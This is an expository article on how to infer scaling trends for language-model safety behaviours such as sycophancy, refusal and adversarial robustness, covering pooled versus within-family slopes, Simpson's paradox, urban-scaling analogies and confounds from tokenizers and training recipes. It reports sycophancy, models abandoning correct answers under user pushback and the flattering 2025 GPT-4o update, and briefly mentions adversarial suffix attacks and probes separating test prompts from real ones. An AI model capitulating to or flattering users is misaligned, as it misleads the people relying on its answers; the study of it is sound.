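# Inferring how safety behaviour scales in one model family from data on many families

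## What does a scaling trend for a safety behaviour claim?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Developers build one by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its predictions improve, and they often release a model in several sizes at once. Researchers can then measure a behaviour at each size, such as how often the model refuses a dangerous request, and plot the results against size. A line drawn through those points is a scaling trend. If a bad behaviour grows with size, the trend can be read as a forecast that the next, larger model will show more of it. Whether that forecast is sound depends a good deal on which models are in the plot. Many plots combine models from several developers, and those models differ in much more than size.

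### Size, compute and the horizontal axis

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, which developers count in millions (M) or billions (B). The training text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Parameters and tokens together fix a second measure of size, training compute: the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that training consumes. The usual estimate is

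C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out for the European Commission's research centre. Running the model forward over one token costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about four. In a mixture-of-experts model, which switches on only part of the network for each token, N should count only the active parameters. The rule is rough but serviceable. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, against 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

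Models with similar parameter counts can differ greatly in training compute. Two model families that recur in this literature are Pythia, which researchers built for studying training, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) gives about 300 billion training tokens for Pythia and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. By the formula, the 12B Pythia model took about 2.2 × 10²² operations. A 14B Qwen2.5 model that saw the whole dataset would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁴, or about seventy times as many, with only slightly more parameters.

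Model sizes range over factors of a thousand or more, so the horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic. In base 10, one unit on this axis is a tenfold increase in size, so the slope of a trend is the change in the behaviour per tenfold increase. Pythia runs from 14M to 12B parameters, which is about 2.9 units.

### Families, recipes and lineages

A family is a set of models of several sizes that a developer releases together under one name, such as Qwen2.5, which ranges from 0.5B to 72B parameters. Its recipe is everything about training except model size: the data, tokenizer, architecture, number of training tokens and post-training.

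Post-training can matter as much as size. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained on examples of instructions and good responses, and often on human ratings of its answers. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, measured how often Google's PaLM models repeated an opinion the user had just stated. Going from 8B to 62B parameters raised the figure by 19.8%, while instruction tuning alone, with the size fixed at 8B, raised it by 26.0%. Some behaviours barely exist before post-training. Across five sets of open models, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that base models seldom drop a stated answer when the user objects, while every post-trained model sometimes does. A plot that includes both base and tuned models therefore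 mixes two training recipes, even if the models all come from one family.

A lineage is the series of models that one developer builds over time. Its recipe may change from one release to the next, or even under a single name. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, noted in 2025 that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch.

### What goes on the vertical axis

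Sycophancy, a model's habit of tailoring its answers to the user's views, is commonly measured by the flip rate. A model flips if, for example, it correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia and then switches to Sydney when the user objects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) defines the flip rate as the probability that the second answer is wrong given that the first was right, and reports rates of 41.8% and 43.1% for the two models it tested.

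Some studies count changed answers without requiring the first answer to be correct. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that this combines corrections with capitulations. They also show that results depend heavily on the user's wording. They ranked ten frontier models by how far each moved when the user asserted the opposite verdict, and again by how far each moved when the user merely disputed the answer. The two rankings were nearly unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. Two plots labelled "sycophancy" could therefore slope in different directions for the same models.

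The attack success rate measures robustness. For example, an attack succeeds if a spam filter built on a language model catches a junk email but lets it through after an attacker appends ten well-chosen tokens. Howe and colleagues count only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack, because otherwise a model that classifies poorly would seem vulnerable to attack. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb, that a model declines.

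The last measure, probe AUROC, concerns what a model represents internally. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to tell test prompts from ordinary users' prompts. Its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe scores a random test prompt above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high value means that a probe can find the information in the activations, but it doesn't show that the model acts on it.

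Rates cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, and a straight line can. Researchers therefore often convert a rate p to its logit,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds, which runs from minus to plus infinity. A line on this scale becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back, flattening near both ends. The conversion is not innocent, though. Suppose that a tenfold increase in size takes one family from 1% to 2% and another from 40% to 50%. In percentage points the second family has ten times the slope of the first. In logits the first family is steeper, at 0.70 against 0.41, because its odds have doubled. Neither scale is the correct one: someone counting expected incidents cares about points, someone comparing proportional changes in the odds cares about logits. A measured rate of exactly 0 or 100% has no finite logit at all, and a family stuck at either end can show no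 trend on any scale. Howe and colleagues used different attack strengths for different tasks to keep their rates away from both.

### Four questions behind one plot

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study tries to estimate its estimand. A plot of behaviour against size invites at least four, and an invented example shows how far apart they can lie. Three developers have each released two models, with these flip rates:

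| Family | 1B | 10B | 100B | Change per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | – | −10 points |
| B | – | 44% | 40% | −4 points |
| C | – | 51% | 50% | −1 point |

Write f_r(x) for the flip rate to expect from a model of log size x built on recipe r.

Developer A may want to know what would happen if it kept its recipe and built a 100B model. The estimand is the change in f_A as x grows while the recipe stays put, which is the within-family slope. If A's line stays straight, the answer is a fall of 10 points, to 10%. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write this kind of trend as

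logit(E) ≈ β_f log C + α_f,

where E is an error rate and the subscript f gives every family its own slope β and its own intercept α. They warn that predictions from such a fit hold only for the scaling strategy of the family in question. They also note that open families typically come in three to five sizes, which is very little to fit a line to.

A researcher may care less about A than about whether scale in general makes models more or less sycophantic. The relevant quantity is then the average slope over recipes, here −5 points. That average is undefined until someone specifies which recipes to include and how to weight them. Ruan and colleagues assembled 21 open families. An average over those could differ from an average over the few companies at the frontier, and each could be correct for the group it covers.

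For a user about to download a 100B model from an untested developer, the best guess is the typical flip rate for models of that size. A line through all six data points rises by about 7 percentage points per tenfold increase in size and gives 45% at 100B. This is a reasonable guess about an unknown model, even though the flip rate falls with size in every family (a reversal known as Simpson's paradox). The developers with larger models in this example happen to use recipes that produce more flipping, and a user who knows only the model's size is right to rely on that coincidence. Developer A would be badly wrong to use the same line to forecast how its own models scale.

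Finally there is A's next release, which is probably what most people have in mind when they worry about a trend. A new release seldom changes size alone. If A moves from 10B to 100B and from its old recipe to a new one, A′, the change splits into two parts:

f_A′(2) − f_A(1) = [f_A(2) − f_A(1)] + [f_A′(2) − f_A(2)],

with x = 1 for 10B and x = 2 for 100B. The first bracket is the effect of size and the second the effect of the new recipe at the new size. Suppose the new post-training adds 25 points. The release then comes out at 35%, which is 15 points worse than the 10B model, although scaling by itself would have helped.

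The training recipe can easily affect a safety behaviour more than model size does. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users complained that it had become obsequious, and the company restored an earlier version within days. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened other parts of the training that kept sycophancy in check. That explanation does not involve size, and nobody could have predicted the problem from a curve of sycophancy against parameter count.

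### How the early trends bent

These distinctions were less prominent when the first results came in, and those results no longer describe current models. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's internal models with questions in which the user first states a view. According to Wei and colleagues, sycophancy rose with size up to 52B parameters, and training on human feedback did not reduce it. Accounts of the field, such as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), still present this finding near the start. Wei and colleagues then found that sycophancy also rose with size in PaLM. Read as percentage points, their figures show a rise of about 22 points per tenfold increase in size between 8B and 62B, but only about 11 between 62B and 540B, so even this one family had no single slope. They saw no clear reason for the effect, but guessed that larger models are simply better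 at working out which answer option matches the user's view. With a different test and later models, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reported that larger models were less sycophantic.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, sought tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes 99 submissions and 11 winners. The organisers checked entries against private models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one family, and most of the winning trends held in most of the families. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks improved again in sufficiently large models. Another task asked models to repeat or capitalise sentences while ignoring any commands inside them. Performance on it improved up to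 about 10²¹ training operations and then got worse, so a straight line fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted further improvement.

The contest entry most informative about model families is NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions containing a negation ("Child does not want?"). *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models from four families on it, using several styles of prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-3 models, changing only the prompt changed the trend. With a plain prompt, accuracy fell from 54% at 350M parameters to 33% at 175B. With a hint about negation, it fell from 55% to 35% and then recovered to 51%. With worked examples that reasoned step by step, it rose from 48% to 65%.

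Their explanation is that the task combines two skills. Let t₁ be the accuracy on the original questions without the negation, and s₂ a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably the model treats a negated sentence differently from the original. Accuracy on NeQA is then roughly

t = t₁s₂ + (1 − t₁)(1 − s₂).

While s₂ is near zero, this reduces to 1 − t₁, so more knowledge lowers the score until the model begins to register negation, after which it raises the score. Knowledge grew steadily with model size, while the ability to register negation appeared fairly abruptly, at a size that depended on the prompt and the model family. Zhang and colleagues offer the formula to explain the shape of the curve, not to predict exact scores.

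In their comparison of families, GPT-3 showed a decline with the plain prompt, while the instruction-tuned "GPT-3 Text Series" showed a U, falling to 31% at text-davinci-001 and then climbing to 56% and 71%. The two models on the rising side, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were later releases for which OpenAI had changed the training and had not disclosed the sizes. This matters for forecasting because the rising side follows successive releases rather than one family, so the plot cannot show how much of the climb, if any, came from scale.

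## What does a slope fitted across families measure?

In the invented table of flip rates, the line through all six models rose with size while every family's own line fell. The difference between the overall slope and the slopes within families has an exact formula, which follows from the definition of a least-squares slope and holds for any set of families.

### Taking the pooled slope apart

Write x for a model's log size and y for its failure rate, and fit a separate line to each family f, with intercept α_f and slope β_f. Every model then satisfies

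y = α_f + β_f x + e,

where e is the model's distance from its family's line. The pooled line ignores family, and its slope is

b = Cov(x, y) / Var(x).

Var(x) is the variance of log size over all the models in the plot. The covariance Cov(x, y) is positive when models of above-average size tend to have above-average failure rates.

Now substitute the family lines into the covariance. The leftovers e drop out, because least squares makes them average zero within each family and leaves them uncorrelated with size there. What remains is Cov(x, α) + Cov(x, βx). Finally, write each family's slope as the mean slope β̄ plus a deviation. Since β̄ is a constant, Cov(x, β̄x) is just β̄ Var(x), and the pooled slope becomes

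b = β̄ + Cov(x, α)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (β − β̄)x)/Var(x).

*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) derives the same formula for cities, with population in place of model size and a city's growth path in place of a family. The language-model version differs in that its averages run over models, so a family with six members counts three times as much in β̄ as a family with two.

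Most people hope to read the mean slope β̄ off the plot. The intercept term, which contains Cov(x, α), is positive when the developers of larger models also have recipes that produce more failures at any given size. The last term, the slope term, is nonzero only when families differ in slope. For the flip-rate table, the mean slope of −5, the intercept term of +9.41 and the slope term of +2.94 add up to the pooled slope of +7.35.

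The division between the intercept term and the slope term is partly a convention, because it depends on where log size is set to zero. An intercept is the predicted rate at that point, which is 1B parameters in the flip-rate table. Moving zero to 10B changes the intercept term to +12.94 and the slope term to −0.59, which reverses the slope term's sign but leaves the total the same. Anyone who reports the terms separately should therefore set zero somewhere sensible, such as the average log size in the data. The slope term is then positive if the steeper families have models near either end of the size range, where points have the most leverage on a fitted line.

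### Two slopes and a weight

A simpler form is available when all families share one slope. A model's distance from the overall average log size is its family's distance from that average plus the model's own distance from its family's average. Squaring and summing these gives a between-family part and a within-family part, with no cross terms, and the covariance with y splits in the same way. Let L be the share of the variance in log size that lies between families. Then

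pooled slope = L × between-family slope + (1 − L) × within-family slope.

The between-family slope is the slope of a line fitted to the family averages, with each average weighted by the number of models in the family. The identity still holds if the families have different slopes, as long as "within-family slope" means an average of those slopes that gives more weight to families with more models and a wider range of sizes.

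Here is an example in which every family improves by 10 points with each tenfold increase in size:

| Family | 0.1B | 1B | 10B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| E | – | 40% | 30% | – |
| F | – | – | 60% | 50% |

The six log sizes are −1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their average is 0.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 5.5. The family averages lie at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and replacing each model by its family's average leaves a sum of 4. So L = 4/5.5 = 0.727. The average failure rates are 15%, 35% and 55%, which gives a between-family slope of +20 points. The pooled slope is then

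0.727 × 20 + 0.273 × (−10) = +11.8 points.

The longer formula gives the same result. The families' intercepts of 10, 40 and 70 make the intercept term +21.8, and there is no slope term.

With these two slopes, the pooled line rises whenever L exceeds one third. L depends on which model sizes the developers released, so the pooled slope can change even when the recipes and the effect of size stay the same. Suppose each developer keeps its recipe and the same average log size, but releases two models a hundredfold apart in size instead of tenfold. L falls to 0.4 and the pooled slope to +2. If the two models are a thousandfold apart, L is 0.23 and the pooled slope is −3.1. Adding a few very small and very large models to a plot could therefore reverse a study's headline result without providing any new information about scaling.

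Epidemiologists use much the same formula. Genser, Teles and colleagues (2015), in *Within- and between-group regression for improving the robustness of causal claims*, write the weight as the intraclass correlation, the share of variance between groups. By their rule of thumb, the total slope is very close to the between-group slope when this share is above 0.7, and close to the within-group slope when it is below 0.3. For an ordinary least-squares line, the exact weight is L calculated from the sizes in the sample.

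In their textbook on multilevel models, Raudenbush and Bryk call a slope that mixes the two levels "an uninterpretable blend" (quoted in Hamaker and Grasman, 2015, *To center or not to center?*). That seems a little harsh if a study also reports L and the two component slopes, but it is a fair description of a pooled slope published without them.

### Simpson's paradox

Families D, E and F, like A, B and C, are a case of Simpson's paradox. The term also covers a trend that is present in every group but disappears when the groups are pooled. Karl Pearson and George Yule described the effect around 1900, and the name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's own numbers for a medical treatment given to some of 52 patients. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated ones,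 so the treatment looks useless. But among men 61% recovered with it against 57% without, and among women 44% against 40%. The pooled rates are equal because men recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, and men made up most of the untreated group but only a third of the treated group.

For model families, the pooled slope differs from the mean family slope only if the same two conditions hold. The recipe has to affect the failure rate and be associated with size. If every developer released the same set of sizes, L would be zero and the two slopes would be equal, however much the recipes differed.

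Pooling can also hide a trend without reversing it. Snijders (2009), in *Introduction to Multilevel Analysis*, reports on 260 bank employees in 31 work groups. Within groups, employees with more control over their work had fewer psychological health complaints (a correlation of −0.19), but groups with more control on average had more complaints (+0.31). The overall correlation was −0.05, which an analyst could easily mistake for no relationship. So a flat line fitted across language model families is no evidence that size has no effect within them. Snijders also warns against treating a relationship between groups as if it held for individuals. For example, richer American states vote more Democratic, even though richer individuals vote more Republican.

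The Stanford Encyclopedia cites simulations in which a full reversal occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables, and adds that this figure depends on the sampling assumptions. In those tables, only chance links the grouping to the explanatory variable. With language models, the same developer chooses both the recipe and the sizes, so the 3% figure gives little reason to expect reversals to be rare.

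Pooling raw answers across families can also shrink a slope measured on the logit scale. Suppose two families each have models of the same two sizes. Failures rise with size from 10% to 23% in one family and from 90% to 96% in the other, and both rises equal one logit. Pooling the answers gives a rise from 50% to 60%, which is only 0.39 logits. Size and family are balanced here, so differences between the recipes don't confound the comparison. The slope shrinks because averaging probabilities and then taking a logit differs from averaging logits. Converting each model's rate to a logit before fitting the line avoids the problem.

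### When to compare only within families

Which slope to use depends on the question and on how the models came to have their sizes and recipes, so we can't choose it from the arithmetic alone.

When a developer wants to know the effect of scaling its own recipe, differences between developers' recipes are a confounder, because they influence the outcome and are also associated with size. A rich company can afford both a larger model and more human feedback, so a plot that pools families mixes any effect of the feedback with the effect of size. Comparing models only with others from the same family, which is called conditioning on family, removes the effect of everything the members share.

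Within-group slopes are not always the causal ones, however. Genser and colleagues, for example, studied 25,817 adults in six American water districts whose water a chemical plant had polluted with PFOA, an industrial compound. Within districts, people with more PFOA in their blood had higher counts of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Between districts there was no such trend, although average exposure differed about twentyfold. They concluded that the within-district trend probably came from differences between individuals, such as how much tap water they drank or how quickly their bodies cleared the compound. The comparison between districts was more trustworthy because the plant, not the residents' habits, had determined how polluted each supply was.

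With language models, the slope within a family is usually less confounded than the slope across families. Developers choose their models' sizes, data and post-training, so size differences between families can come with differences in the other two. Models in one family share most of their data and post-training choices. Agreement between the two slopes is mildly reassuring, but Genser and colleagues treat it as necessary, not sufficient, for a causal claim.

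Conditioning on family stops working when the failure rate has influenced which models are in the family. Suppose a developer trains two versions at 10B, with failure rates of 20% and 40%, and two at 100B, with 30% and 50%. The average failure rate rises by 10 points between the two sizes. If the developer releases only the versions that fail less than 45% of the time, the public sees an average of 30% at 10B, a single model with 30% at 100B, and a slope of zero. No regression on the released models can recover the 10-point rise. An analyst can introduce a similar bias by drawing the family boundaries after looking at the results, for example by deciding that a large model with an awkward failure rate belongs to a different family.

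In a subtler case, a developer tests its largest model, dislikes the result and gives only that model extra safety training. The family's models then no longer share one training recipe, and the slope combines the effect of size with the effect of the developer's response to the test. Whether this is an error depends on what the slope is meant to estimate. A customer who expects the developer to respond the same way next time may want the combined effect, but a researcher studying the effect of size under a fixed recipe needs the version without the extra training, which may never have been released.

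### Cities have the same problem

Researchers who study cities have argued for years about what such a slope measures, with far more data than exists for language models. They fit power laws, Y ∝ P^β, where P is a city's population and Y is a quantity such as its built-up area or total wages. On logarithmic axes, the exponent β is the slope of a straight line. Most studies estimate β from many cities in a single year, but many readers take it to describe what happens when a city grows.

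Marquis and Barthelemy compared how built-up area rises with population within individual cities over time and across different cities. In most of the individual cities, area grew roughly in proportion to population, an exponent of about 1, though in some cases the density changed at some point. Across the 19 cities, the exponent was only 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.6, a city with twice the population covers about 1.5 times the area, which would suggest that cities become denser as they grow, but most of these did not.

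Their formula accounts for the difference, and they also show how it could arise. Suppose every city spreads in proportion to its population, but switches to denser building once it passes a certain size. Larger cities are more likely to have switched, so the level of a city's line is associated with its population. The exponent across cities then falls below 1, even though each city's own exponent is 1 except briefly, when it switches. The equivalent for language models would be developers adopting a different kind of post-training once their models reach a certain size.

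Nineteen cities is a small sample, but earlier work on a larger one points the same way. In *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) followed 275 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016. The exponent for built-up area averaged 0.89 across cities and 1.17 within individual cities over time, after they excluded extreme values. When they split the cities by whether area had grown faster or slower than population, both groups had similar cross-sectional exponents, below 1 in every year. The cross-sectional exponent was therefore almost no guide to which kind of growth the cities in the sample had undergone.

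The pattern also appears in research institutions. Burghardt, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions*, found that collaborations grow faster than the number of researchers at an institution, with an average exponent of about 1.2. The exponents varied between institutions much more than chance would produce, and exponents measured across institutions did not represent how most individual institutions grew.

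Wages show the largest gap. Across 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent was 1.13 in 2006, close to the 1.17 that one theory of social interaction predicts. The average exponent within individual cities over time was between 4 and 5. This comparison needs more care than the one for area, because wages tend to rise over time even in a city whose population doesn't change. In a slow-growing city, dividing the total rise in wages by the small rise in population gives a very large exponent that has little to do with size.

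That complication also limits the analogy. A city's history resembles a lineage, in which years pass and methods change between one size and the next. The members of a single model family usually appear at about the same time, so general progress in the field should affect their slope less. The area figures are therefore a better parallel for a family, while the wage figures are more useful as a caution about successive releases.

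### When the slopes agree

Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2019), in *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities*, make the case that the two kinds of exponent can be reconciled. They studied 5,507 Brazilian municipalities between 1998 and 2014 and related the exponent within a city, β_i, to the exponent across cities, β_T:

β_i = β_T + ε + F / ln b_i.

Here F is the logarithm of the growth common to all cities, b_i is the factor by which the city's population grew, and ε reflects any drift in β_T. If the common trend raises wages by 5% a year and a city's population grows by 1.5% a year, an exponent of 1.13 across cities becomes about 4.5 within that city, which is in the range Marquis and Barthelemy observed.

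When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the common trend from GDP, the individual exponents clustered around the cross-sectional one. The exponents for water network length did not, perhaps because β_T was falling over the period. Restricting the sample to fast-growing municipalities also brought the averages closer together, but only 13 municipalities had grown more than fourfold.

Marquis and Barthelemy object to this kind of reconciliation because the agreement appears only after dividing by a quantity estimated from the whole system. The objection seems too strong as a general rule, since removing a trend that affects every city equally is reasonable if the question is about size rather than time. A more serious weakness is that the derivation assumes every city starts on the cross-sectional line, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

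Both sides accept that agreement is possible. Marquis and Barthelemy point to Kleiber's law, by which an animal's metabolic rate rises with roughly the ¾ power of its body mass. They consider that exponent meaningful because organisms of very different sizes face similar constraints in transporting energy through their bodies, so a large one is approximately a scaled-up small one. Cities, by contrast, have separate histories and planning regimes. For language models, the question is whether a 70B model from one developer is approximately a scaled-up version of a 7B model from another.

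Marquis and Barthelemy write that any heterogeneity among cities pushes the cross-sectional exponent away from the individual one, but by their own formula the two agree whenever the intercept and slope terms vanish or cancel. Similarly, the slope fitted across model families can match the slope within one family even if their recipes differ enormously, provided that the differences are unrelated to size.

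With few families, a family's average size and the effect of its recipe can be strongly correlated by chance. Even if developers drew their recipes at random, this correlation would have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n families. For five families this is 0.5, easily enough to distort the pooled slope. Matching sizes across families by design is safer than relying on the differences to average out.

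*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small language models acting as agents tend to repeat a tool call that they have just seen fail. It rightly bases its claim about scale on comparisons within families, rather than on the line fitted across them. Within families, the larger model showed the weaker tendency in both test environments. Models of similar size from different families could differ by several nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7. The paper also extends the pooled line to estimate a threshold about ten times beyond the sizes measured, but leaving out one of the six models at a time gave estimates ranging from 20B to 79B parameters.

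## What differs between families besides size?

The parts of a training recipe distort a size trend in different ways. Some raise or lower a whole family's results by roughly the same amount, and comparing models only within families removes their effect. Others differ between a family's small and large models, so they also distort the within-family slope. A few change only where the models appear on the plot, without changing the models themselves.

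### Placing a model on the size axis

Parameter count and training compute can rank the same models differently, because developers choose how many tokens to train on. Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model. Other families follow no fixed pattern. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists the token budgets of 56 open models. In Qwen1.5, the models up to 4B were trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, and the 7B and 14B models on 4 trillion. In Qwen2, the 0.5B model was trained on 12 trillion, and the 1.5B and 7B models on 7 trillion. If longer training makes a failure rarer, comparing these Qwen1.5 models by size exaggerates the benefit of extra parameters, and comparing the Qwen2 models understates it.

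Release date also matters, because newer small models tend to be trained on far more tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion, so their training compute is similar (7.2 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ operations). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the two models also perform similarly on benchmarks. If both were plotted by performance against parameters, a ninefold increase in size would appear to achieve almost nothing.

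Plotting against compute solves that problem, but it changes what a slope means. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives training budgets of 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens for the 2B, 9B and 27B models. The largest model therefore has 13.5 times the parameters of the smallest but used about 88 times the compute. If a failure rate rose by 10 points over that range, the slope would be 8.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters but only 5.1 per tenfold increase in compute. The choice of which parameters to count affects the slope less. Gemma 2's embedding table, which stores a vector for each entry in the vocabulary, makes up 23% of the 2B model and 4% of the 27B. Leaving it out widens the family's size range slightly and lowers every slope against parameters by about 8%.

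Mixture-of-experts models are harder to rank by size. The largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has 235B parameters but uses only 22B of them for each token. Suppose it fails 30% of the time and the dense 32B model fails 20% of the time. The failure rate then rises with size if size means total parameters, but falls if it means active parameters. Measuring size by training compute also puts the 235B model below the 32B one, since both trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The Qwen team found that its mixture models match dense ones with a fifth as many active parameters, which would make the 235B model equivalent to a dense model of about 110B. But that equivalence comes from capability benchmarks and may not hold for refusal or sycophancy. It seems safer to fit the dense models alone and then check whether the mixture models fall near the line.

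### Tokenizers and comparable units

Some studies describe a model by its loss, the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Loss in nats per token isn't comparable between families, because their tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of pieces. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the standard conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (nats per token) ÷ ln 2.

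It can reverse a ranking, as with these two invented models:

| Model | Nats per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| H | 2.2 | 4.8 | 0.66 |

Model G has the lower loss per token, but H predicts the text better. H's tokens are longer, so each one is harder to predict, but H needs fewer of them to cover the same text. A gap of this size in token length is realistic. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten current tokenizers and found that text per token differed by about 20–50% on most kinds of text, and by 100% on emojis and digits.

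Token budgets have the same defect. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) trained 988 models with controlled average token lengths. For a fixed amount of compute, the best ratio of data to parameters stayed close to 60 bytes per parameter as token length changed, so the best number of tokens per parameter varied. The ordinary subword tokenizers it tested average 3.71 to 6.16 bytes per token, which would put the best ratio between about 16 and 10 tokens per parameter. Two families with the same number of tokens per parameter may therefore have been trained on quite different amounts of text for their size.

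*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) uses untrained models to show that bits per byte isn't neutral between tokenizers either. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V entries, so its loss is log₂ V bits per token. By Limisiewicz and colleagues' figures, Llama 3's tokenizer has 128,000 entries and averages 4.57 bytes per token, which gives an untrained model 3.71 bits per byte. SuperBPE, a tokenizer whose entries can span several words, has 200,000 entries and averages 6.16 bytes per token, which gives 2.86. The second model scores better before any training because its tokenizer already has entries for common phrases.

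Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models that shared one network design and the same training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. Across four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and the score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, whereas a useful measure would have had a strongly negative correlation. Comparisons between families still need the correction to bits per byte, but a small difference in bits per byte is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

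Schaeffer and Koyejo also found a pooling error. Earlier researchers had defended another supposedly tokenizer-neutral loss by its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, over runs with models from 33M to 1.13B parameters. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted the average for each model size from both measures, the correlation fell to 0.057. The two measures had looked interchangeable because larger models did better on both. Model size was the confounder in that study of tokenizers, but in a plot of safety behaviour against size, the tokenizer is the confounder.

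Tokenizers affect robustness tests more directly. An attack that appends ten tokens adds about 40 bytes of ordinary text to model G's input and 48 to model H's. The number of possible suffixes also depends on vocabulary size. Gemma 2's vocabulary is twice as large as Llama 3's, so it allows about a thousand times as many ten-token suffixes. This could help the attacker find a suffix that works, or it could just slow the search. Fixing the suffix length in bytes would make the lengths equal, but the number of possible suffixes would still differ.

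Comparing models within one family avoids the problem, but the results can still depend on the task. When Howe and colleagues attacked Pythia models with random tokens, extra attack compute typically helped less against larger models than against smaller ones on a password-matching task, but more on a task about word length.

*TokSuite* (2025) separates the effects of tokenizer and size better than most studies. It trained models that differ in their tokenizers, and also trained one Llama-style design at three sizes. Going from 300M to 7B parameters raised average accuracy on clean questions from 78% to 93%. Robustness to altered text barely changed, except for a modest improvement on noise. So if two families differ in this robustness, their tokenizers or data are more likely to be the cause than their sizes.

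### Families that do not share one recipe

Comparing models within a family holds the training recipe fixed only if the developer used the same recipe for every size. In three widely used families, the smaller models were trained differently from the larger ones. The differences involve distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match a larger "teacher" model's probabilities, and pruning, in which the developer removes parts of an existing model.

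| Family | Smaller members | Larger members |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B: distilled from a larger model | 27B: trained from scratch |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B and 3B: pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, then distilled | 11B and 90B: Llama 3.1 text models with image adapters |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B and the 30B mixture: post-trained by distillation | 32B and the 235B mixture: four-stage post-training |

In the *Gemma 2* report, a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled from a 7B teacher. Models with 200M, 400M and 1B parameters had perplexities (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 23, 19 and 17 from scratch, and 21, 17 and 15 with distillation. Distilling every size leaves the trend much the same. In the released family, though, only the two smaller models were distilled. Doing the same here would give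 21, 17 and 17, and the benefit of going from 400M to 1B would disappear. The gain may also differ between abilities, as *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports.

Llama 3.2 is hardly a family for this purpose. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the 1B and 3B models were pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained with the 8B and 70B models as teachers. A copy of the model card hosted by NVIDIA gives a budget of up to 9 trillion tokens. Applying the 6ND formula to that budget omits the compute used to train the parent and the teachers. For the 11B and 90B models, Meta added image-processing components to Llama 3.1 text models and trained those components without changing the language parameters. A line through all four sizes therefore mostly compares small, pruned students with models from the previous release.

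Qwen3's larger and smaller models were trained differently after pretraining. The two flagship models went through four stages: worked examples of long reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, further training to combine reasoning with direct answers, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including matching human preferences. The smaller models instead learned from the flagships' outputs and probabilities, which took a tenth of the GPU hours. One would expect habits such as deference to the user to change in the fourth stage, which influenced the smaller models only through what they learned from the flagships.

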